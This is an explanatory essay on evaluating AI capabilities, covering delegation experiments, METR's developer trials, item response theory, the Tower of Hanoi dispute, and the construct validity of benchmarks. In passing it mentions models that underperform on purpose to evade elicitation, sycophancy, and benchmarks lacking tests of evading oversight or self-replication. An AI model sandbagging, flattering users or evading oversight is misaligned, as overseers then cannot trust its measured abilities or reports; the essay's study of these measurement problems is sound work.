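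Similarity could also explain the result for successes. People were always predicting performance on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem may have counted for more simply because the two were alike. If similarity were the explanation, failures on hard problems would also have counted for more than failures on easy ones. Failures on easy problems counted for more instead, so the results for failures are better evidence for the ability model, even though the effect is smaller than for successes.

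### Sixty chances to learn

Because people can learn little from a single answer, Dreyfuss and Raux also studied what they believe after seeing many. Their main theorem concerns someone who projects fully (λ = 1), knows how well people do, and can give an AI easy tasks, hard tasks, both or neither. Giving the AI no tasks is always a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because the person sees no results that could contradict a low opinion of it. Giving it only one kind of task is never an equilibrium, because if the AI does better than people on that kind, the person infers that it has higher ability and is therefore better at the other kind too.

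The person will settle on giving the AI both easier and harder problems when its combined success rate is high enough. This can be a mistake, as the delegation experiment shows: people solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Suppose a participant sees the AI's results on equal numbers of each and thinks that success follows the logistic curve common in school testing. The ability estimate that fits best is then the one that predicts the right total number of successes.

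| | Easier problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| People's success rate | 78% | 23% |
| AI's success rate | 66% | 66% |
| AI's success rate according to the best-fitting ability | 90% | 42% |

The best fit has the AI outperforming people on both kinds of problem, but it outperforms them only on the harder ones. Someone who reasoned this way would assign both kinds to the AI.

In the experiment, participants made 60 decisions, 30 for each kind of problem. For each decision, they saw a problem, gave it to a person or the AI, and learned whether the one they chose had solved it. At the end, they chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind, for a larger bonus. Giving the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI would produce an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving them all to the AI.

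The researchers varied only how they presented the AI. One group met an AI named "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group heard only about a "black box". Of the 59 people in the Morgan group, 34% ended up using the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black-box group. The best choice was also less common in the Morgan group (55% against 73%). Both groups could have learned the same facts from their 60 decisions, which suggests that the human-like presentation affected how people interpreted those facts.

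These figures come from a second round of the experiment. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had registered a plan for 300 to 320 participants and predicted that the black-box group would less often use the AI for everything and more often make the best choice. In the first round, with 309 participants, only the first prediction held. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many participants had misjudged which problems people found harder, so they repeated the experiment with the labels "grade school" and "high school". The effect on using the AI for everything is therefore fairly well supported. The effect on making the best choice is based on 117 people and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

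The participants also learned more than the extreme form of the theory would predict. At the start, the Morgan group's average estimate was that the AI would solve 89% of the easier problems. By the end, that estimate had fallen to 71%, close to the true 66%. The group also thought that people solved 72% of the easier problems, so many of those who gave the AI every problem may have considered the two about equally good at the easier ones. More than half of each group made the best choice. The experiment shows that some people can reach a poor decision after 60 observations and that a human-like presentation makes this more common, but not that most people get stuck on a wrong belief.

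Their choices also limited what they could learn, because they never saw how the AI would have done on the problems they gave to a person. On average, the Morgan group gave the AI about 14 of the 30 easier problems, and the black-box group gave it between nine and ten.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern outside mathematics in a study of 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. Those who saw a parenting chatbot make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make were less interested in using it (39% versus 49%) than those who saw equally useless but more understandable answers.

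The theory also predicts that, as an AI improves, someone who projects fully will start using it later than they should, because strong results on one kind of task do not make up for poor results on the other. Once the AI's overall record passes people's, this person will give it every task at once, including those that people still do better.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People can keep a wrong belief even about work they know very well. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers still thought the tools had made them faster.

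The developers in the trial kept their belief despite their experience, but METR did not test how they had formed it, so the trial does not show that a broad category such as "coding" caused it. A simpler explanation is that developers who finish a task with AI never see how long the same task would have taken without it. They can compare it only with their memory of other tasks or with a guess. METR could detect the slowdown because it randomized when developers could use the tools and compared the times across many tasks.

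The slowdown may have been temporary. According to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), the data for the first trial came from February to June 2025, and a new experiment began that August with more developers and newer tools. METR estimates that returning developers took 18% less time to finish tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference or slowing developers down.

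METR considers these numbers unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The true benefit could therefore be much larger than the estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up, unlike those of early 2025. The developers' own reports can't reliably show by how much, since the first trial showed how wrong such reports can be.

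When METR published the first result, its researchers worried that readers would conclude that AI tools were not generally capable or useful. They had recently published other research in which AI systems completed tasks that take people one to two hours. A company can't predict how beginners or newer tools will perform from a result about experienced developers using the tools of early 2025. Bowley describes the opposite mistake in 2026, when some posts presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

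### When evidence does correct the belief

Evidence can correct a belief only if the person already considers the truth possible. To learn separate success rates for algebra and word problems, an evaluator must allow that the rates could differ and record which kind of item each answer belongs to. The evidence must also distinguish between the possibilities. If a test contains only algebra items, even an evaluator who allows for two rates will learn nothing from it about word problems.

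The person must also keep collecting results on the tasks their belief is about. Someone who has decided that an AI is useless at word problems, and never gives it any, will not find out that a newer version can solve them. They can check by giving it a few from time to time, even when they expect it to fail. To know whether the AI helps, they also need results for similar work done without it, as in METR's trial.

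Sometimes people already have enough evidence but misread it. *Learning to Unlearn* (Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié, 2025) is a theoretical study of people who choose in turn between two options. Each person has a private clue and sees the earlier choices. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time and the first two people choose the same option. The third person should then follow them even if her own clue points the other way, and so should everyone after her. Ten identical choices therefore contain no more information than the first two, which justify odds of at most about 5 to 1 that the option is right. Someone who counts every choice as a separate clue will get odds of nearly 5,000 to 1. Ten companies that buy the same AI system after reading the same benchmark score can mislead an eleventh in this way.

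In the same study, people can pay to learn how to interpret earlier choices correctly. Fedyaeva and colleagues prove that a run of wrong choices eventually ends, even if nobody adds new facts to the public record, provided that learning this always remains worthwhile and those who learn it have at least some minimum chance of choosing differently from the crowd. But the proof concerns an idealised model, and real evaluators may not know that they have anything to learn.

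Considering more possibilities also slows learning. For this reason, Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call human projection a bias. A user with little information may do well to start by judging tasks by how hard people find them, and someone who judged every task separately might learn so slowly that they missed useful ways to use an AI. An evaluator who splits 1,000 mathematics items into 100 topics of ten items each also learns slowly about each topic. If the system solves five of the ten items on a topic, and the evaluator starts with no opinion about it, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 23% to 77%.

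## Stating the claim and the assumptions behind it

Nobody can test the belief that a system is "good at mathematics" without knowing which problems count, how often the system should solve them and what help it may have. Someone who holds a belief this vague can explain away almost any result. The first step in checking the belief is to rewrite it as a claim that a result could contradict.

### Five parts of a testable claim

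A testable claim names

1. the version of the system,
2. the task population, meaning all the tasks the claim covers and how common each kind is,
3. the conditions, such as tools, time and number of attempts,
4. the success rule, which decides what counts as doing a task, and
5. the reliability, or how often the system must succeed.

For the invented system, the claim might be: "Version 2, with one attempt and no calculator, gives the right final number for at least 80% of the word problems in a ninth-grade textbook." The system solved 90 of the 200 word problems on its test, or 45%. If the textbook's problems are similar, the claim is false, even though the same test seemed to show that the system was good at mathematics.

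A product name often doesn't identify which version of a model was tested or under what conditions. Under Carro and colleagues' framework, evaluators record whether the model had further training for a particular purpose, whether they tested the bare model or a finished assistant, and how much text the model could produce.

The task population needs the most care. Burden describes a task by all the features that can vary, such as a maze's width, height and walls, and by how often each variation occurs. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and users can always invent more, such as asking for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem. No test can sample all these combinations well, so a narrower claim is easier to support. The claim should also match the intended use. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that will mostly judge whether reviews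 of romantic comedies are favourable. A good test for it would contain more of these reviews than a general test of film reviews.

A single answer is weak evidence about a model's reliability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar items. A single failure may come from ambiguous wording, an unlucky run or software that misread the answer, and a single success may also be a fluke.

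It is harder to show that a system cannot do something than to show that it can. An evaluator can show that it can by finding one set of acceptable conditions under which it reliably succeeds, but to show that it can't, they would have to rule out every such set. It is more honest for them to report the conditions they tried, for example, "Version 2 solved fewer than half of the word problems with each of four prompts, with and without a calculator." Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. Even if a model can't create malware, inexperienced programmers might be able to use the model to create it.

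Claims that compare systems need still more detail. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses claims that one self-driving system is safer than another. Crash reports to the US road safety agency count incidents but don't adjust for distance, so a company whose cars drive more miles tends to report more crashes. Dividing by miles helps only if the cars drove on similar roads in similar conditions. Severe crashes are also so rare that showing a difference in their rates takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

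### What a result takes for granted

Even when a claim is precise, a result supports it only if several background assumptions hold. An evaluator can look for evidence against each one. One assumption concerns the harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory during a test.

| Assumption | Observation that would show it false |
|---|---|
| The items represent the task population | The system does much better or worse on a random sample of the real work |
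| The system had a fair chance | Another prompt, tool, time limit or harness raises its score considerably |
| The grading is right | An expert who rereads the answers disagrees with many of the grades |
| The system did not know the answers beforehand | Its score drops on new items that people find no harder |
| A test made for people means the same for a model | The model passes but fails simple tasks that people who pass can do |

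What an evaluator can conclude from a score depends on which assumption fails. If the system had no fair chance, a low score is poor evidence of inability, but a high score would still be evidence of ability. A high score is poor evidence of ability if the system already knew the answers, though a low score would still count against it. If the items don't represent the real work, the evaluator may be able to keep the result and narrow the claim to the kind of items on the test.

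*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible sign of contamination in AIME, the mathematics exam. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so the newer exam was probably no harder. But the models scored lower on it, perhaps because their training data included questions from the older exam.

Better elicitation can give a system a fair chance to show what it can do, but may not reveal the abilities of a system that underperforms on purpose.

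### Why a score needs a theory of capability

The evaluator also has to decide how a capability produces right and wrong answers. Jo and Wilson argue that every evaluation already relies on a theory about this, and that evaluators should state theirs openly. A plain average treats all items as equally informative. Item response theory, which many standardised tests use, allows for differences between items:

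P(correct) = σ(a·θ − b)

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how strongly success on the item depends on ability, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Under this theory, two systems with the same average score can have different abilities because they failed different items.

Cognitive diagnostic models, another family of theories, replace the single ability with a list of skills. In one version, a system that has every skill an item requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A system that lacks any of those skills answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut.

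Suppose the invented evaluator assumes that algebra items require only algebra, while word problems also require turning text into an equation. If the system can do algebra but can't turn text into equations, its results imply that s is 0.05 and g is 0.45. Guessing right 45% of the time is hard to believe unless the problems are multiple choice, so the evaluator should suspect that the system can turn some kinds of text into equations and not others. The evaluator would have had no reason to suspect this from the plain average of 85%.

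Jo and Wilson applied different theories to the same answers from seven open models on eight tasks. One model had the same accuracy on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm, but item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on sarcasm because those items were easier. Under one theory, only weak social reasoning could explain the models' poor results on a film recommendation task. Under a second theory, gaps in knowledge of the world could also partly explain them, so the models received markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

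One objection is that developers use benchmarks mainly to check quickly whether a change has helped, and simple averages are good enough for that. Jo and Wilson don't object to this use but point out that people often repeat the scores later as evidence of what a model can do. Another objection is that evaluators should care whether a score predicts results in real use, whatever it measures. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction matters more than a neat interpretation, but think a theory makes clear what the score is supposed to predict.

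A stated theory can still be wrong. If social reasoning has nothing to do with recommending films, a precise estimate of social reasoning from a film-recommendation task will mislead people. Jo and Wilson therefore suggest analysing the results under several plausible theories and reporting where the conclusions differ. They ask evaluators to record this comparison on an "Evaluation Card", along with what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve, and which conditions they varied or held fixed.

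### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin consider a model capable of a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Burden interprets "tried" to mean that the model's output is best described as directed at the task. On this reading, a model that refuses a request or answers a different question has not shown that it is incapable.

An evaluator who believes a model is capable could excuse any failure by claiming that the model didn't fully attempt the task, so they need evidence besides the failure itself, such as a refusal or an unfinished answer.

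Philosophers have raised another objection to such accounts of human ability. A person with a severe phobia of spiders might succeed in picking one up if she tried, but we may still want to say that she can't, because she can't bring herself to try. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is in a similar position. A regulator who worries that someone will get around the training should treat the model as capable, while a customer can't rely on it for a legitimate request that it might refuse. They can both be right if each states whether a refusal counts as inability.

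Tools can cause the same kind of disagreement. Almost any language model can multiply large numbers with a calculator, so if evaluators don't state whether the model had one, they may disagree only about what "the model can multiply" means. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that philosophers have no agreed account of human ability, but think ideas from that debate can still help in judging models.

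### Can reasoning models solve the Tower of Hanoi?

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how much can depend on these details. Shojaee and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

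The models had to write out every move without tools, and a single illegal move meant failure. They did well on small puzzles, but above a certain size their success rate fell to nearly zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. As puzzles neared the size where the models failed, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks", and some critics of AI took this as proof that the models could not reason at all.

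Lawsen (2025) replied with three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. First, the solutions to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles were too long for the models' output limits, and one model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Second, some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Third, when Lawsen asked four models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded. Some of these objections were sound, even though the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of the reply and Lawsen later said he had meant it as satire, according to timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025).

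The objection about River Crossing is correct. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, so counting these cases as model failures was a grading error. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version of the paper. They replied that most of their models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

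The output limit explains less than Lawsen first thought. At about ten tokens (pieces of words or numbers) per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, while 13 disks would take about 82,000. In a corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit but argues that the models choose to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models usually make an illegal move long before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255, which a choice to save space wouldn't explain by itself.

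A small error rate could still produce a sudden collapse in accuracy. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time (0.99³¹), the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. Its skill at choosing a move would be the same in all three. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that errors compound quickly because each extra disk doubles the length of the solution.

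Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out a build-up of small errors as the explanation by turning off the randomness in one model's choice of words. The model still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. But a model can make mistakes without randomness, so small errors could still have built up. A constant error rate would not by itself explain another of their results, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

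Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the solution method, and the models still failed at about the same point. This suggests that they had trouble carrying out a long procedure, whether or not they knew the right one. *LEAD* (2026) uses a test that could distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks. The model gets the best strategy and must write both its next move and the resulting position.

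Lawsen's programs fit the same explanation, since a model can write a short program without making thousands of moves itself. But he ran only a few trials, and Shojaee and colleagues note that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare using tools to a student using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Someone who only needs the puzzle solved would have no reason to forbid the program, so the two sides were partly testing different claims.

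In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the experiments with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. In ten attempts at each size, the model still struggled from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they had trouble with as few as four disks, mostly because they moved the same disks back and forth without reaching the goal. So more elaborate elicitation can also lower a score.

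For River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easier than it looks because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same two trips until everyone is over. So the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is to work out.

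The part of the original claim that held up is much narrower than the headlines. Several 2025 reasoning models, working without tools, could not reliably complete the Tower of Hanoi with about eight or more disks, even when the answer fit within their length limits. The experiments don't support the broader conclusion that such models cannot reason or plan, or Lawsen's conclusion that the failures came only from length limits. They also don't show how newer models would do.

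### One model, two harnesses

Letting two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns changed the harness and made the results worse. In the following invented example, a change of harness raises the score. A model takes the same benchmark twice on the same day, scoring 60% with the standard harness that the benchmark's makers use for every model and 95% with a harness designed by the model's developer. The developer's harness keeps notes on what the model has done so far and shows it the relevant ones at each step.

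The 60% score is the one to use for comparing the model with others on the standard harness. Treating the missing 40 points as a limit of the model would be wrong, because the second score shows that it can do more of the benchmark.

The score of 95% supports the claim that the model, with its developer's harness, can do nearly all of this benchmark's tasks. A company that will use the model with that harness should give this score more weight, provided its own tasks resemble the benchmark's. But if an evaluator compares the 95% with a rival's score on the standard harness, the difference could come from the models, the harnesses, or both. The rival might also score higher with software from its own developer.

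The 35-point difference comes from the harness, not from progress over time, because both scores are for the same model on the same day. The two scores alone don't show which of the harness's features caused the difference. To find out, someone would have to change the features one by one.

Harding and Sharadin would count both harnesses as background conditions for the same model. Someone buying a finished product might prefer to treat the model with each harness as a separate system. Either description works as long as the claim names the harness. Neither score shows how well the model would do outside the benchmark.

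### When an exam for people is given to a model

Even with the right harness and perfect grading, a test score can mean something different for a model than for a person. Burden gives the example of a dog taking a written intelligence test. It would score zero, partly because it can't read, so we would learn little about its intelligence. Conversely, a model can pass a test without having the ability it measures in people.

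Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) call this "potemkin understanding" in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, after the story of fake villages built to impress a Russian empress. An exam can be short because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. If a few well-chosen questions catch all those misunderstandings, a person who answers them correctly must understand the concept.

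To make this precise, let *f* be a way of understanding a concept, which gives an answer *f*(x) to every question *x*, and let *f*\* be the correct one. *H* is the set of all the ways in which people understand or misunderstand the concept. A set of questions *S* is enough to test a person if

for every *f* in *H*: if *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

The condition doesn't apply to a model whose way of answering is not in *H*. Such a model can get every question in *S* right and still get others wrong. An examiner who assumes it understands the concept has the same problem as the evaluator with one success rate for all of mathematics, because the truth is not among the possibilities either of them considers.

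Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and then to recognise examples of each concept, produce new ones or edit existing ones. Models that defined a concept correctly often failed to apply it. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

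Jo and Wilson cite this work as evidence that models break assumptions that are reasonable for people. But people can also recite definitions they can't apply. If people who define a concept correctly fail the follow-up tasks about as often as the models do, the definition was a poor test for both. To find out, evaluators need to give people and models the same tasks under the same conditions, for the reason Millière and Rathkopf gave when discussing comparisons with human subjects.

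Elicitation also matters, because a model that has to fill the gap at once may choose a bad rhyme that it would have corrected with time to check its answer. Newer models often have that time. Not all exams rely on definitions, and one that asks students to write a poem in a given rhyme scheme would have caught GPT-4o's mistake. The findings therefore give more reason to distrust exams that test mainly definitions than to reject every exam written for people. An evaluator can check an exam by choosing concepts on which the model got full marks and asking the model to use each one in several new ways.

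## Checking whether a capability category holds together

An evaluator can make a precise claim about mathematics and still be wrong to treat mathematics as one ability. The invented system is much better at algebra than at word problems, but the shared label hides this difference. Psychologists call the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name the jingle fallacy. The jangle fallacy is the opposite mistake, assuming that two things differ because their names do. For example, if a benchmark labelled "symbolic reasoning" is mostly algebra, someone who sees high scores on both it and an algebra test will count one ability as two.

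The jangle fallacy can also lead people to underrate a system. An evaluator may refuse to use the invented system for "symbolic reasoning" because nobody has tested it under that name, even though its algebra results already measure that ability.

To catch these mistakes, an evaluator can define the ability, list its parts, check which parts the test items cover, and then compare the scores of many systems on several tests.

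### Defining the ability and listing its parts

People use the same word for different purposes. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. Branford and Kraft follow Wallach and colleagues in distinguishing the background concept, which includes everything people mean by a term, from the systematised concept, which is one clear definition for one purpose. Evaluators need such a definition before they can check whether a test measures the capability.

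Suppose a wholesaler wants the invented system to price orders that customers send by email. "Mathematics" here means turning a written order into the right total. The system has to find the quantities and prices, set up the calculation, do the arithmetic, and notice when an order is incomplete. The 800 algebra items test little of this. The 200 word problems test more of it, but if every problem has an answer, they don't test whether the system notices missing information. The wholesaler should therefore ignore the overall 85%, start from the 45% on word problems, and write some incomplete orders to test that.

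Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part of a composite ability separately. For example, the GSM8K paper says its school problems are hard because they require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so the model in the paper had a calculator. Bean and colleagues would build the calculator into the benchmark so that everyone tests under the same conditions. They would also rate how much of each skill every problem demands, as the ADeLe method does. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people use it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning.

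Their review also shows how often benchmark makers do such checks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for benchmarks of language models. An AI model narrowed 2,189 matches to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. Only 53.4% of these papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

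These percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers read by two experts each, agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability being measured, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Analysing errors is an easy way to test a category. If the invented system fails most word problems because it misreads long sentences, the items are measuring reading as well as mathematics.

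### Which parts the items cover

A list of parts is most useful when an evaluator checks each benchmark item against it. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues did this in *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), using a list from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The list names 13 capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as presenting false information as fact.

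The researchers had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. Experts had labelled 597 of the questions themselves, and the model's agreement with them, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

Coverage was very uneven. More than 100,000 questions received the label "tendency to hallucinate" (make things up). Only 31 tested offensive cyber capabilities, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five tested autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

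The best-covered labels also combined questions that measure different things. TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, contributed 738 questions on hallucination, written to draw out false answers. MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, contributed 88,648, most of them ordinary factual questions on which any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. A model that gets a date wrong is then in the same category as one that invents a source. "Unreliability" could mean failing unusually hard problems or doing worse in some academic subjects than in others. Most of the questions about "misalignment" came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories.

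Some of this confusion comes from the labelling. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions written by experts, and Gemini labelled 1,852 of them as tests of hallucination, 1,852 as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and 1,855 as tests of unreliability. Counts this close suggest that it often applied the three labels together rather than separately. The zeros are easier to believe, because it is hard to see how an exam question could test whether a model evades oversight. But they apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and acknowledge that developers also use specialised evaluations, which are often confidential.

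### Whether the scores agree

Reading the items may not reveal that two similar-looking tests depend on different abilities, so an evaluator can also compare many systems' scores on both. If the tests measure the same ability, systems that do well on one should also do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on each test should also correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

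The table shows invented correlations between four tests across several hundred systems. A correlation of 1 means the scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such pattern.

| Invented data | Mathematics A | Symbolic reasoning | Mathematics B | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics A | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
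| Mathematics B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Reading | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

Scores on the two mathematics tests agree only weakly, because Mathematics A consists of algebra and Mathematics B of word problems. Mathematics A agrees much better with symbolic reasoning, and Mathematics B with reading. The table therefore contains one jingle (tests with the same name that measure different things) and two possible jangles (tests with different names that may measure the same thing).

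A latent factor model explains such a pattern by a few hidden abilities, called factors:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one system's scores, f is the list of its levels on the hidden abilities, and e contains whatever affects only one test, such as confusing instructions, together with chance. L is a table of loadings, which state how strongly each score depends on each ability. If every score and factor has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, two of the rows might be

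Mathematics A = 0.8 · f₁ + e₁

Mathematics B = 0.8 · f₂ + e₃

Suppose symbolic reasoning also has a loading of 0.8 on f₁, reading has a loading of 0.8 on f₂, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. Then two tests of the same ability correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two tests of different abilities correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, as in the table. In practice, the evaluator has only the correlations and uses software to find loadings that would produce them.

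We can state both kinds of validity in terms of L. If tests *a* and *b* are meant to measure ability *c* and test *d* is not, L(a,c) and L(b,c) should both be above zero, and L(d,c) should be smaller than either.

In an exploratory analysis, the software can link any test to any factor. In a confirmatory analysis, the evaluator states beforehand which loadings must be zero, so the data can contradict the category. If the evaluator predicted that both mathematics tests would load on one factor and the other two tests on another, the model would fit badly. But scores on two tests can also correlate for reasons unrelated to ability, such as both tests being multiple choice, so it helps to include tests of the same ability in different formats.

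### Whether "safety" differs from general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. If they don't, a developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark results. Finally, they made higher scores mean safer on every safety benchmark and calculated how closely the models' ranking on each one matched their ranking by capability.

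| Label | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Machine ethics | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Machine ethics | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with enough context | 0.77 |

The high correlations suggest a jangle, in which "alignment" and "truthfulness" are largely new names for what capability benchmarks already measure. Ren and colleagues note that pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, but this is a low baseline for judging correlations with a summary of 12 tests. If that summary captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark has a correlation with it of about √0.708, or 0.84. The correlations for MT-Bench, TruthfulQA and ETHICS are still close to 0.84. Chatbot Arena,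 where users vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of only 0.62.

The label "machine ethics" is an example of the jingle fallacy, in which one name is used for different things. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, MACHIAVELLI measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games, and the sycophancy test measures how often a model repeats the user's preferred answer. More capable models scored higher on ETHICS but were also more sycophantic. A buyer who saw only a high "machine ethics" rating could wrongly expect a model to avoid sycophancy because it had passed a test of moral knowledge.

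The choice of formula can change what a label means. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of it, averages the squared difference between confidence and result, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 because the second model is more accurate. In Ren and colleagues' data, rankings by Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 for a measure that isolates calibration error.

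A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age, and more training may likewise improve truthfulness and mathematics separately. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good either, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Their result supports only the narrower conclusion that, among the chat models of early 2024, a higher score on several safety benchmarks was poor evidence of progress on safety in particular.

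### Factors in the scores of 4,395 models

Ryan Kearns, who co-wrote the benchmark review, applied the factor model to a much larger sample in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The correlation between tasks averaged 0.64. It reached 0.93 between two tasks about recalling details from lists, but was only 0.11 between a task about sports and a puzzle about liars.

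Kearns suspected that a factor common to all the tasks might simply reflect the size of the models. He therefore let a model's abilities depend on its number of parameters, *n*, which are the values that training adjusts:

f = w · log n + u

Here w is how strongly size affects each ability, and u is what size doesn't explain. He also changed the scale of the scores, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow.

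A plain factor model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns's model added size and changed the scale, and its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. He concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by size. But when he changed the scale without adding size, the two shares were nearly unchanged, at 41% and 37%. The change of scale therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor. The number of abilities an analysis finds can depend on a technical choice such as the scale.

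Size explains some of the agreement between tasks. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

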